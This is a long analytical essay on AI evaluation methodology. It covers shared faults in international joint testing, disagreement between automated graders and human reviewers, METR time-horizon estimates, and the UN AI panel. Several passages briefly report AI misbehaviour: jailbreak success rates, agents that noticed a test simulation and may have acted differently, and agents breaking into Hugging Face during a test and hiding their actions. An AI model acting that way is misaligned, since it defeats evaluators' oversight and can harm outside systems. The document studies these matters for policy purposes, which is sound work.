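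*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports such faults in the cyber tests of the agent exercise. The three institutes used Intercode, a public set of 79 tasks in which an agent must find a hidden flag, and Cybench, a harder set of 40. They ran a version of Cybench that the US center had programmed, although the United States did not take part in the exercise.

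The instructions for one Intercode task told the agent to open "encrypt.txt", but the file was called "encrypt.py", which caused 4 of 10 attempts to fail. In another task, the agent had to download a file that opened normally in a web browser, but the test environment could not find the website. Both models failed this task in all 10 attempts.

To see how common such problems were, the testers searched the logs for phrases such as "service unavailable". They found signs of a technical fault in 13% of one model's failures and 40% of the other's. Agents could often have worked around the fault, so these figures don't show how many failures it caused. But any institute that used the same tasks and environment would probably have underestimated the models in the same way. The institutes discovered these faults by reading individual attempts. Comparing their scores would not have revealed the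 faults, because the scores would have agreed.

When evaluators share tasks, any lack of realism in those tasks can also affect all their results. The tools in the fraud and data-leak tests were all simulations of real services. A simulated search of GitHub, a site where programmers share code, did not support a common search command, so agents that used the command correctly failed. At least seven English test runs contained signs that the agent had detected the simulation, so it may have behaved differently than in real use.

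### Automated graders and human reviewers

An evaluation can produce thousands of replies, so testers often use another AI model to grade them. This is another possible source of shared error, because several institutes may use the same grader, and the grader comes from the same industry as the models they are testing.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) compared one such grader with human reviewers in the February 2025 exercise. The tests covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to trick a model into ignoring its instructions. In six of the ten languages, the grader disagreed with the reviewers on more than 5% of replies. Disagreement was highest for Japanese, at 18.9%.

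The Japanese institute's detailed results show that a low rate of disagreement can conceal a serious weakness. On one set of 400 prompts, human reviewers judged 81 of the first model's replies unacceptable, but the grader caught only 41 of them. It caught 11 of the second model's 30. The grader never rejected a reply that the humans had accepted, so it disagreed with them about acceptability on only 10% of the first model's replies and 5% of the second's. Yet across both models it missed more than half of the unacceptable replies, often because a reply began with a warning and then gave the harmful information.

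The agent exercise used two graders so that the institutes could compare them. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, one grader's verdicts differed from the human reviewers' in about 23% of cases on average, and the other's in about 28%. If the graders' mistakes were independent, both would be wrong in about 6% of cases. The real figure is probably higher, because both were usually too lenient and both did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

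Korea's additional tests show how sharing graders can leave a result unexplained. Korea compared large and small versions of several models, using the same two graders as Singapore. Larger models usually behaved more safely, but one large model did worse than its smaller version on fraud. Seah and colleagues suggest that the graders may have mislabelled some replies. A different grader or a human check of the replies could have tested that explanation.

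Human reviewers disagreed too. A model gave similar answers in English and French when asked how someone might disable copyright enforcement in a "digital war". The English reviewer thought the answer was too vague to help an offender, but the French reviewer did not. In Korea, four reviewers disagreed significantly on several replies, and one reviewer sometimes reversed an earlier judgement.

The Japanese reviewers could see the grader's verdict and the model's name while they worked, and they recommended hiding both. Reviewers who see another verdict first may shift their own towards it, as in the experiments on social influence. For the agent exercise, Singapore moved the grader's verdicts to a separate document, although reviewers could still consult them.

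Reviewers from different countries noticed problems that a single team might have missed. One prompt, about infringing the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, was meant to test a model's response to wrongdoing, but the Canadian reviewers pointed out that the poem had been out of copyright in Canada since 2016. The Japanese institute found that attempts to trick one model into breaking its instructions succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English, a difference that institutes testing only in English would have missed, however many of them there were.

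### How far benchmarks agree and what they cover

Two benchmarks can seem to measure the same ability and still give very different results. In the agent exercise, the models had to find hidden flags in both Cybench and Intercode. With the standard instructions, one model solved 67.5% of Intercode tasks and 10.5% of Cybench tasks, while the other solved 56.5% and 8.2%. The choice of benchmark affected the success rate more than any other factor the institutes examined.

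Both benchmarks ranked the models in the same order, but with only two models this would happen half the time by chance. A government that wanted to know whether these models could carry out cyber attacks might still have drawn opposite conclusions, depending on which benchmark it used. Cybench has since become too easy for the best models, as Mythos Preview's perfect score showed, so it can no longer reveal differences among them.

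Tests of conversation and tests of action also gave different impressions of safety. In February 2025, human reviewers judged an average of 85.1% of one model's replies and 73.7% of the other's acceptable. When the institutes tested agents that could use tools, the average pass rates for two models were about 46% and 23%. These figures show that a good result in conversation is weak evidence about what a system will do when it can send money or files. They do not measure how much less safe agents are, because the models and tasks differed and an agent could fail just by being unable to complete a harmless task.

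Public benchmarks left important gaps. The institutes had only 156 tasks per language for the fraud and data-leak tests. Almost all came from seven existing benchmarks, with Kenya's ten tasks the main exception, and the institutes had to rewrite some questions as instructions. Reviewers disagreed about what the safe behaviour was for some tasks, such as whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name.

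Developers produce some of these benchmarks. In the February 2025 exercise, the organisers tested models from Mistral and Google using prompts that included 251 adapted from a Meta benchmark. Meta had no obvious interest in the result, but its researchers had decided which kinds of attack the benchmark covered. An evaluator that uses another company's benchmark is independent of the developer it is testing but still relies on the industry's view of what could go wrong.

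Translating an English benchmark covers more languages but not necessarily more hazards. Adan and colleagues mention AfroBench, which covers 64 African languages but adapts many of its tasks from English. A model may do badly on such a task because it handles the language poorly or because the task doesn't suit the setting. Tasks written locally, such as Kenya's on fraud, are more likely to reveal harms that the English benchmarks miss.

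### Many readings of one set of data

Evaluators can also analyse the same results separately. In the agent exercise, different institutes examined different aspects of the cyber results, and they didn't always agree. One statistical analysis found no significant effect from changing the agents' instructions. Another section of the same report concludes that the standard instructions worked best and that more structured ones reduced performance, with one model's success on Intercode falling from 56.5% to 50.8%. Both could be true if the sample was too small to establish a modest effect, but each on its own would give readers a different impression.

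Summaries can introduce further errors. The full report found that the model labelled E did worse at higher temperature settings, which make replies more random, while model F was hardly affected. UK AISI's summary swaps the two models. The detailed results support the full report, with model E's score on Intercode falling by 39% between the lowest and highest temperatures.

METR's measurements of AI agents are a more influential example. METR finds out how long skilled people need for each of a set of tasks, then estimates the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, which it calls the model's 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon, the length of task that the model has an 80% chance of completing, is shorter. Analysts compare successive models to see how quickly AI is improving, and usually express this as the time it takes the horizon to double.

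METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives several doubling times, depending on the starting date. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK institute gives another, for METR's 80% horizon:

| Reading of METR's data | Doubling time | Growth in one year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| METR, 50% horizon, since 2019 | About 196 days | 3.6 times |
| METR, 50% horizon, since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
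| METR, 50% horizon, since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| UK institute, 80% horizon | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |

These figures could all be correct, since they cover different periods and levels of reliability, and the most recent period contains the fewest models. But the choice between them matters a great deal to a government planning a year ahead. If a model can now do tasks that take a person one hour, then in a year the slowest rate would bring it to tasks that take less than four hours, and the fastest to tasks that take about two working days.

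METR and the UK institute both found rapid progress, but they relied on shared data, so their findings are not two independent pieces of evidence. Comparing them can show how much the answer depends on the choice of period or threshold, but not whether METR's tasks are unrepresentative or its estimates of human working time are too high. In March 2026 METR corrected its calculations, which lowered the time horizons of some recent models by up to 20%. Any analysis that used the January figures would have needed the same correction.

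In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated its time horizon at 11 hours under one scoring rule and over 270 hours under another. At a doubling time of four months, that gap equals roughly a year and a half of progress. METR did not consider either figure robust, and had said in May that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. If METR had published only one estimate, others could have repeated it without knowing how much it depended on the scoring rule. Publishing both told readers more than a second institute would have by applying the same rule to the same attempts.

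### Which agreed practices would make evaluations more alike

In February 2026 the network published eight points on which its members agreed, listed in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. An agreement of this kind can make results easier to compare without reducing the variety of tests. The difference depends on whether two institutes could follow the rule and still choose different methods:

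| Agreed practice | Likely effect on the variety of methods |
|---|---|
| State the purpose of each evaluation | None |
| Explain methods well enough for others to repeat the work | None, and outsiders can find mistakes |
| Match the effort to bring out a model's abilities to the purpose | Small, unless one procedure becomes standard |
| Check the quality of the design and results | None, if each institute makes its own checks |
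| Report each evaluation separately | None |
| Make the main findings easy to understand | None |
| Estimate uncertainty and imitate real conditions | Small, unless everyone imitates the same conditions |
| Consider different languages and cultures | More variety |

The members have agreed in writing mostly on how to report their work, not on which tests to run. If the first two practices had been in place for the pilot, readers of its SQuAD2.0 scores would have seen that the American team had worked harder to get a high score.

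The network went further at a meeting in Seoul later in 2026, when it completed its first guidance for outside evaluators. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance covers how to select benchmarks, make settings and scoring comparable, and bring out a model's abilities. Advice on how to choose benchmarks leaves evaluators free to choose different ones, whereas a recommended list would lead most of them to the same few. Common scoring criteria would prevent accidental differences like those on GSM8K. But if the network had settled on a single scoring rule for GPT-5.6 Sol, all the evaluators might have reported the same figure, either 11 hours or 270 hours.

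The guidance also draws heavily on one member's work. It builds on an American document about benchmark evaluations, and NIST had already noted that the consensus published in February reflected many of the American center's efforts. Members may well have adopted these ideas because they were good, but if the American document omits a weakness in current tests, the other nine members are more likely to overlook it.

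The members left five questions open in February:

- whether an evaluation should start from a theory of how a model could cause harm;
- what to prioritise when money and time are short;
- which information to share;
- how flexible a template for reports should be;
- how to test a whole AI system and not only the model inside it.

A shared template would mainly affect how evaluators present their results. A shared theory of harm or list of priorities would narrow the range of tests much more, because it would affect which hazards anyone looks for.

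Three members have since published papers, each on a different one of these questions. Singapore wrote about testing whole systems. Canada argued for publishing as much as possible while withholding details that could help attackers or let developers train their models on the test questions. Withholding these details is often justified, but then fewer outsiders can check the test for faults.

Writing about priorities, France recommends that evaluators decide which government decision their work will inform, start with quick tests, and investigate further only if these find something. This is sensible advice for an institute with a small budget. But if all ten members began with the same quick test and it failed to detect a hazard, none of them would investigate further.

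## Whether an international panel reduces or increases independent evaluation of AI

An international panel could make evaluations more alike, even without prescribing tests, if institutes and their funders look only for the hazards it emphasises. It could also draw their attention to hazards that nobody is testing for. Two international teams now review AI research for governments, and their work so far gives some evidence on both possibilities.

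### Two reviews of the same research

Neither the UN's panel nor the *International AI Safety Report* tests AI systems. The General Assembly created the UN panel by consensus in August 2025, with resolution 79/325. The panel must publish an annual report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of civilian AI, and can add thematic briefs when it sees a need. The *International AI Safety Report* covers only the risks of general-purpose AI and ways to manage them.

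| | UN panel | *International AI Safety Report* |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 40 experts with three-year terms | Over 100 experts, led by Yoshua Bengio |
| Role of governments | The General Assembly appoints the members | Some 30 countries and international bodies nominate advisers, who comment on drafts |
| Money and staff | Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund; secretariat in the UN's digital office | UK government; secretariat in the UK AI Security Institute |
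| Final say over the text | The members | The writers |
| Main publications | Report in July 2026, brief in September 2026 | Interim report in May 2024, full editions in January 2025 and February 2026 |

In February 2026 the Assembly approved the 40 members proposed by the Secretary-General by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay voting against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The American delegation called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and said that AI governance was not for the UN to dictate. This was mainly an objection to international rules, which the panel has no power to make. Even so, a government that holds this view is unlikely to rely on the panel's reports, and many of the leading AI developers are American.

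The members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI come from 37 countries, and only China, Germany and the United States have two each. Eight are from Africa, whereas Kenya is the only African member of the network of national institutes. According to the panel, the members had three months after they met in March to produce their first report. They met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online.

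Governments approve the IPCC's summaries but not the panel's text. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI for the September brief, states that the findings need no UN review or approval and that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work.

### How a panel could reduce diversity

The case against an international panel is that it would leave fewer independent lines of evidence. The panel would attract money, experts and access that would otherwise go to separate evaluators. Evaluators and governments would begin to defer to it, and its agreed text would hide disagreements that might have prompted somebody to check.

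A panel could do more harm by changing how evaluators think than by taking their money. Suppose eight institutes assess the same hazard, and their errors have a correlation of 0.3. By the formula for averages, they are equivalent to 2.6 independent assessments. If the panel absorbed so much money that two institutes closed, the remaining six would be equivalent to 2.4. If all eight survived but adopted the panel's assumptions, and the correlation rose to 0.5, they would be equivalent to only 1.8.

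### Money, experts and access

The panel has named its donors but not said how much each gave, so outsiders cannot compare its budget with a national institute's. A body that runs no tests needs no computing clusters and few engineers, and probably costs far less than one that does. Japan helps fund the panel and also runs a national institute, so a country can support both.

The loss of experts' time is easier to estimate. If each online meeting lasted 90 minutes, a member who attended all of them would have spent about 14 working days in meetings over three months, plus time spent reading and drafting. A large research centre can absorb that loss, but it could matter much more in a country where only a handful of people know how to evaluate advanced models.

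The panel has no right to inspect or test models, so it does not yet compete with national institutes for access. dpa-AFX reports that after the September brief, Guterres encouraged experts from AI developers and national institutes to engage further. If developers began briefing the panel instead of giving national institutes access, one company presentation would replace several sets of tests. There is no sign of this so far, and the institutes' access already depends on the developers.

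### Who relies on whom

The clearest case of reliance is between the two syntheses. The July report of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites the *International AI Safety Report* at least seven times, on subjects from mathematics competitions to the misuse of open models. One of these citations supports the "evidence dilemma", the idea that governments must either act on AI before they have enough evidence or wait until it may be too late. The panel's website presents this as a challenge that its own report identifies. Because the panel took the idea from the earlier report, a minister who reads both may wrongly think that two teams reached it separately.

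Bengio's leading role in both teams adds to the overlap. If the errors in two reports have a correlation of r, the reports are equivalent to 2/(1 + r) independent ones, or 1.25 if r is 0.6. Nobody has measured the actual correlation. Bengio is one author among many on both teams, and his role does not show that either text is wrong. But he has warned for years about losing control of AI, so governments should be especially reluctant to count the reports as two separate confirmations on that subject.

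Officials can also mistake a review for a test. In the United Nations press release on the July report, Amandeep Gill, the envoy whose office coordinates the panel's secretariat, described the report's statements about AI and inequality as "independently verified". The panel had reviewed studies on the subject but had not repeated them. Kendall and Jarvis had used the same phrase about the UK institute, which did run its own tests.

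National institutes show little sign of deferring to either synthesis. The UK institute houses the secretariat of the *International AI Safety Report*, yet it published its Mythos result two months after the report had described such attacks as unreliable. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026) summarises a February discussion of the report among Bengio, UK institute director Adam Beaumont and Singapore's minister Josephine Teo. The British and Singaporean institutes both continued their own work afterwards. The network of institutes built on an American document when it completed its guidance on methods in Seoul. So far, the institutes have done more than the UN panel to make their methods alike.

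### Developers' evidence in an independent report

*UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) points out that the panel warns against developers testing their own models, yet bases its claims about AI's capabilities heavily on evidence from developers and organisations close to them. The critics, who work at Umeå University in Sweden, do not oppose having a panel, and one of them, Virginia Dignum, sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating it.

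Their criticism is only partly right. For the general trend in capabilities, the panel uses benchmark scores collected by the research organisation Epoch AI and the company Scale AI, and METR's time horizons. None of the three develops leading AI models, though all need access to them. On cyber attacks, the panel depends much more on a developer. For the discoveries made by Mythos Preview and similar models, it cites Anthropic and Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. Mozilla's figures are a useful outside check. It fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. But Mozilla used Anthropic's model with Anthropic's permission, and could not compare it with models it had no access to.

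Tucker and colleagues also ask who might influence the panel. It has not published its members' financial interests, the size of its donations or any conditions attached to them. They stress that this is not evidence of improper influence, but note that the European Medicines Agency keeps a searchable database of its experts' interests and that the IPCC has a committee that reviews confidential declarations. In July they asked whether governments could filter the panel's findings. The panel had already claimed full discretion over the content in its disclaimer, and the September press release rules out UN approval more explicitly.

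Independence from donors and governments would not prevent ordinary mistakes. The July report states that AI developers reportedly use AI to generate 75% of their new code, but its only source is a blog post by Google's chief executive. The report's summary says that "over 60% of jobs in 2018 compared to 1945 are new", but the main text gives roughly 60%, for the United States alone, and compares 2018 with 1940. Neither mistake changes the report's conclusions. A second team could catch both by checking the sources, but would repeat them if it relied on the UN report.

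### What the agreed text leaves out

The panel says its mandate is to document scientific disagreements as well as consensus. It does this well where published studies conflict. For instance, it reports that employment of American workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI has fallen by about 15% relative to other workers, but that Danish data show almost no effect. The economic forecasts it cites range from a productivity gain of less than 1% over ten years to a tenfold rise in output if AI automates nearly everything.

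The panel's members affirm only broad agreement with the report, which does not show how they differ. Tucker and colleagues call the result a "smoothed broad consensus". They ask the panel to explain how it weighs evidence, what level of support counts as consensus and what happens to minority views.

Some members have since spoken about risk in public. The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* reports that a journalist at a September event asked about a former Anthropic employee's claim that the people building AI thought it could wipe out humanity by 2030. Joëlle Barral, a panel member and an executive at Google DeepMind, answered that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Bengio distinguished what scientists know about the risks from what they can plausibly extrapolate, and said that experts still disagree about the extrapolations. The two statements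 are compatible, but a reader of the July report cannot tell which extrapolations each of them accepts.

The *International AI Safety Report* has shown that an international team can publish a dissent. Its interim edition of May 2024 included a note that Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's representative among the advisers, thought the report's language could make humanity's outlook seem bleak whatever anyone did, and that this might weaken its influence on policymakers. The dissent is of limited use to an evaluator because it concerns the report's tone and no test could settle it.

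The best-supported objection to the UN panel is that it hides scientific disagreement. This probably harms ministers more than evaluators, who read the underlying studies and can see where results conflict.

### Two readings of one incident

*AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the first thematic brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, shows why a panel's choice between explanations matters. It concerns the agents that broke into Hugging Face during a test at OpenAI. The panel describes the incident as a combination of a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it.

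Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the panel treats a failure of corporate oversight mainly as a technical problem with the model and neglects established ways of holding companies liable. The press release is more balanced than this suggests. It calls the neglect of basic cybersecurity the "immediate lesson", and then describes a more serious concern, that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and hide their actions.

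Governments would respond differently to the two explanations. If OpenAI's security was the main fault, inspectors should examine how companies isolate their tests. If the training methods were the main fault, evaluators should look for similar goals in other companies' models, however well those companies isolate them. Both explanations could be true, and an evaluator who accepted only one would stop looking for evidence of the other. The panel interprets facts that others established, so the brief does not contain a second investigation that could help decide between them.

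### Whether separate lines of evidence have disappeared

The last step of the argument, that fewer independent lines of evaluation survive, has no direct support yet. No national institute is known to have dropped a test or closed because an international panel had covered the subject.

An international panel may threaten other syntheses of the evidence more than it threatens testing. National science councils, industry groups and research centres also assess AI, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI calls their work valuable but limited by geography, sector or a lack of continuity. It presents itself as "the first global scientific body on AI", although the interim edition of the *International AI Safety Report* had appeared two years earlier. A finance ministry looking for savings could take such statements as a reason to stop paying for a national review. The country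 would then lose the people best placed to notice anything the panel had overlooked.

### How a panel could create new lines of evidence

The opposing argument starts from how few countries can evaluate advanced AI. The network of national institutes covers 35 of the UN's 193 members, counting the EU's 27 member states. Some of the other 158, such as China and India, have considerable expertise, but most do not. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters is in the United States and 15% is in China. The panel also cites a UN estimate that 118 countries take no part in the main discussions on AI governance.

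For a government without evaluators, a panel's report does not displace any domestic work. The report gives that government access to existing evidence but does not by itself add new evidence, and the government could already read what the UK institute or METR publishes. However, it may trust the panel more. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* argues that scientific advice to governments needs both political legitimacy and freedom from political influence. Its author, Tony Oweke, has negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries. A government that distrusts British or American institutes might accept the same finding from a panel whose members it helped to appoint.

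The panel would add new lines of evidence only if it also led somebody to do new research. It could do this by identifying gaps, and its July report lists seven areas in which the panel cannot yet draw confident conclusions. They include the effects of AI on jobs, the use of AI by non-state groups to make biological weapons, and whether any existing AI rules are effective. The list does not describe the experiments that would fill these gaps. Climate modellers had more guidance when they designed shared experiments around questions left over from an IPCC report.

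The panel is more specific about neglected languages, citing a study of machine translation into Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and Ethiopia. The software translated "smallpox" as "syphilis" and "intravenous antibiotics" as "intravenous insecticides". The panel also notes that tests of whether AI will help a fraudster may not suit East Africa, where a scam might use mobile payments and a local language. An institute could build a test from either example. Kenya's tasks for the network's exercise on agents had begun to cover this kind of fraud before the panel existed.

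The members' backgrounds help to explain what the report covers. At least seven of them co-wrote studies that it cites, including Anna Korhonen and Tuka Alhanai on underserved languages and Sonia Livingstone on children. Tucker and colleagues complain that the emphasis on advanced AI and catastrophic risk mirrors the research interests of some prominent members. Members' interests also brought in languages and children's rights, so a diverse membership can broaden a synthesis. But a subject may receive little attention if none of the 40 members studies it.

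Four of the report's seven chapters on particular fields deal mostly with topics such as health, employment, human rights and culture, so the critics overstate how much catastrophic risk dominates it. Their complaint better fits the panel's first brief, which was about losing control of AI agents, although the July report had listed the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance among the likely subjects. The Hugging Face incident was a good reason to change the order, but if dramatic incidents keep determining the agenda, assessment of slower harms and less prominent languages may be delayed.

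The panel's website offers the summary of the July report in the UN's six official languages, but the full report only in English and French.

### What governments have funded or founded since

The July report suggests national and regional safety institutes, secondments of technical staff to regulators, and public datasets and benchmarks for neglected languages, all of which could lead to new evaluation. It also mentions the Secretary-General's proposed Global Fund on AI as a possible source of money.

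By early October 2026, none of these suggestions had produced a new evaluator attributable to the panel. The network of institutes still had the ten members it began with in 2024. Three months is too short for a government to approve a budget, recruit staff and test a model, so this is weak evidence about whether the panel will eventually lead to new evaluators.

The most visible political response since then favours a central body. According to dpa-AFX, 22 countries adopted a declaration on 21 September that AI must remain under human direction and control, after an initiative by the leaders of Finland and Norway. Guterres noted its call to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI reaches certain levels of capability. The panel released its brief the same day, so the countries must have prepared the declaration beforehand,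 and the brief cannot have been its main cause.

An institution that verified AI systems would affect independent evaluation much more than either synthesis does. It might increase such evaluation by obtaining access that no small country could negotiate alone and sharing it with several teams. It might also reduce such evaluation by running one official test, which developers could cite when they refused access to anyone else.

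### Considerations about knowledge and considerations about rules

Cihon, Maas and Kemp drew their arguments about centralisation from the history of trade, environmental and other international bodies. The last column below applies their points to scientific assessment.

| Consideration | Direction | For rules | For knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political power | For centralisation | A strong body can get states and companies to comply | It could secure access to models |
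| Efficiency and participation | For | States can negotiate in one place | Governments can read one review, but lose a second check |
| Slowness and brittleness | Against | Outdated rules are hard to replace | One outdated view of the evidence reaches everyone |
| Breadth against depth | Against | Strict rules deter states from joining | A text that everyone accepts may be vague |
| Forum shopping | Depends on the design | States look for the body with the most favourable rules | Officials look for the most convenient expert |
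| Policy coordination | Depends on the design | Rules on related subjects fit together | Shared terms make findings comparable |

Political power, the trade-off between breadth and depth, and policy coordination mainly concern rules rather than scientific findings. Contradictory rules from two governments on the same AI product impose real costs on its maker, whereas contradictory findings about the product may let a government discover that one of its tests is faulty.

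Efficiency is the consideration that differs most between negotiating rules and assessing evidence. Much of the repeated work is waste when several bodies negotiate the same rule, but repetition also helps teams assessing the same evidence find mistakes, as the three institutes did on the mathematics benchmark. A small country with few officials still saves a lot of work by reading one report, but this does not require other countries to stop producing their own.

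The UN panel has been fairly quick so far, publishing its brief about two months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, but its mandate is less flexible. The General Assembly excluded military AI when it created the panel, which probably made agreement easier. The panel therefore treats the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies as outside its remit wherever the military domain is involved. If the most serious evidence concerned military systems, the panel could not assess it without a new decision by the Assembly.

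Forum shopping works differently with scientific reports because they are not binding. If there are two reports, a minister can quote the more convenient one, but critics can quote the other. Having only one report would prevent the minister from choosing, but critics would then have to produce their own evidence.

The United States voted against the panel as an attempt to govern AI, even though the panel is not allowed to prescribe policy. This vote suggests that governments do not fully trust scientific assessment to stay separate from regulation. They may fear that an agreed scientific text will later become the basis for rules they do not want, which would give them a reason to fight over the panel's membership and the wording of what it publishes.

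Cihon, Maas and Kemp conclude that the outcome depends on the details of the design, and that locking in a bad central institution could be worse than fragmentation. For assessment, that risk seems lower as long as a panel controls neither access nor tests, because evaluators who disagree with it can continue their work.

### What it is too early to know

The UN panel has been working for about seven months, and its members' terms run until early 2029. It is too early to tell whether it will correct its own mistakes, depart from the *International AI Safety Report* when the evidence changes, or keep its donors' funding if it publishes something they dislike.

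The panel's effect on funding for independent evaluation will remain hard to measure even after several years. If a government founds an institute in 2028, the reason may be the panel, an incident or a neighbour's example. A government that decides not to found one because it considers the panel sufficient may leave no record of that decision. Researchers would learn more from interviewing budget officials than from counting institutes.

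It is easier to investigate whether the two syntheses make the same mistakes, provided both teams answer the same questions before the outcomes are known. Suppose each made 20 forecasts and got five wrong. If their errors were independent, they would be wrong together on about one question, and on four or more only 0.5% of the time. Four shared errors would therefore be strong evidence that the errors were not independent, though this could be partly because some questions were hard for everyone. Three shared errors would happen by chance about 7% of the time, so they would be much weaker evidence. The July report describes trends and possible futures but does not list forecasts that anyone could score this way.

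## Institutional designs that keep parallel national research going

The people who first argued for two international reports wanted governments to help write one and scientists to control the other. The UN panel and the *International AI Safety Report* overlap more than those people intended. Later proposals added votes, conference surveys and competing risk models, but none guarantees that several teams will test the same AI system. That would take further rules about access, funding and the order in which people share their conclusions.

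### Two reports with different jobs

A year before the General Assembly created its panel, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI’s Risks* that no single institution could lead the world to scientific agreement on those risks. They drew on a workshop that the Carnegie Endowment and the University of Oxford had organised in July 2024.

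They argue that governments want conflicting things from an assessment. A report on only the most advanced systems would frustrate countries that worry more about missing the benefits of AI, among which they count China and France. A broader report takes longer and gives governments more to disagree about. Insisting on peer-reviewed research excludes the newest results, many of which companies keep private, but relying on companies brings conflicts of interest. Officials who help with the drafting are more likely to accept the findings, but they slow the work down and may dilute it, especially where scientists have to estimate how likely future outcomes are.

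They therefore recommended two reports. The UN would publish a broad report on AI's risks and benefits every few years, which governments would help write. A separate body would report at least once a year on the risks of advanced AI. Independent academics would control the text of this second report, and officials would do little more than endorse its list of questions.

For the UN report, they compared three existing bodies:

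| Body | What governments do | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC (climate) | Approve the summary line by line | Findings feed directly into policy | A report usually takes five to seven years |
| IPBES (biodiversity) | Help set the scope and approve the summary in less detail | Accepts indigenous knowledge and sources without peer review | Less consistency and less relevance to policy |
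| UNSCEAR (atomic radiation) | Supply data and comment on drafts, but do not approve them | Scientists keep control, and the General Assembly acknowledges the reports | Suits a stable field and a committee of 31 countries |

Pouget and colleagues preferred the IPCC's approach, though they doubted that the UN could repeat it. They thought the radiation committee's approach would work less well, because AI changes quickly and involves far more money and national rivalry than radiation science.

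The annual report needed a permanent host. They rated three candidates on competence, independence, inclusiveness and robustness, meaning the ability to keep working when members or funders fall out:

| Candidate | Competence | Independence | Robustness | Inclusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of national institutes | Uncertain | Mixed | Strong | Weak |
| OECD | Strong | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
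| International Science Council | Uncertain | Strong | Mixed | Strong |

They called the OECD arguably a more reliable choice than the network because it already publishes expert reports every year, but China belongs to neither. The International Science Council, a non-governmental federation of scientific organisations, has members almost everywhere but often raises money one project at a time. They advised against putting the UN in charge of both reports, since a political dispute over one could affect the other. If there could be only one report, however, they thought a UN-led scientific report would be the most viable.

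### Coordination without entanglement

Pouget and colleagues wanted the two reports to support each other but warned against tying them too closely. If the independent report had to wait for the UN's, a diplomatic delay would hold up both, and the independent report's writers might feel pressure to match the UN's findings. The UN should also not rely on the independent report as its only source on advanced AI, because countries that felt excluded might then reject the UN's report too.

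They suggested a formal agreement under which the UN would request the annual report as one input to its own. The two bodies could also send observers to each other's meetings, hold joint events and share advisers or staff. A good report can have influence without any such link. The Stern Review, the British government's 2006 study of the economics of climate change, shaped UN work simply because people found it useful.

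Sharing staff would undermine part of the plan, because an expert who works on both reports can carry the same mistake into each. Observers would provide much of the coordination without this risk if they read the other body's text only after finishing their own.

### What the UN created instead

The General Assembly chose a design closer to that of the radiation committee. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the panel's members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. They set up working groups as needed and brief the Assembly up to twice a year. Governments can give their views at these briefings but do not approve the panel's text.

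The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is as broad in scope as the 2024 proposal recommended. Its July report covers seven themes, from agriculture to democracy, according to The Indian Express' *Why the UN’s first scientific report on AI wants governments to act*. But the panel also does the fast, narrow work that the proposal assigned to the other body. It released its September brief as an "advance unedited version" while world leaders were meeting in New York.

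The *International AI Safety Report* has also continued, with its secretariat still in the UK institute. Governments therefore have two syntheses that scientists control, both of which cover loss of control of AI, and none that governments helped to write. Pouget and colleagues had warned that a purely scientific process at the UN might gain little of the legitimacy that universal membership can bring. The American vote against the panel only weakly supports that warning, because the United States objected to any UN role in governing AI and might have liked a report negotiated between governments even less.

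The two syntheses select evidence differently. The panel's co-chair Maria Ressa told reporters that the panel required broad scientific consensus before including a finding (The National, *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation*, 2026). Bommasani notes that the safety report's writers judge a source by its originality, impact and transparency, and do not require peer review. Readers can compare the two to look for findings that the stricter standard excluded, but the comparison would be more informative if the two teams had fewer people and sources in common.

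### Votes, conferences and risk models

An earlier proposal, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* by Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), described a Commission on Frontier AI that would bring experts to a common view. Their group included Bengio and researchers at Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They wanted a clear buffer between the experts and government officials, and doubted that a commission with broad political representation could build consensus effectively. They thought smaller, less formal panels might respond faster.

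Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, tried to give governments influence without a veto. A committee of 15 to 20 experts with no direct ties to government or industry would draft an annual report, and a council of 40 member states would vote on it. Changing the experts' wording would take a two-thirds majority, or 27 states, but any state could add a dissenting footnote. Approving the report would also take two-thirds, so 14 states could block it, whereas the IPCC's consensus rule lets a handful do so.

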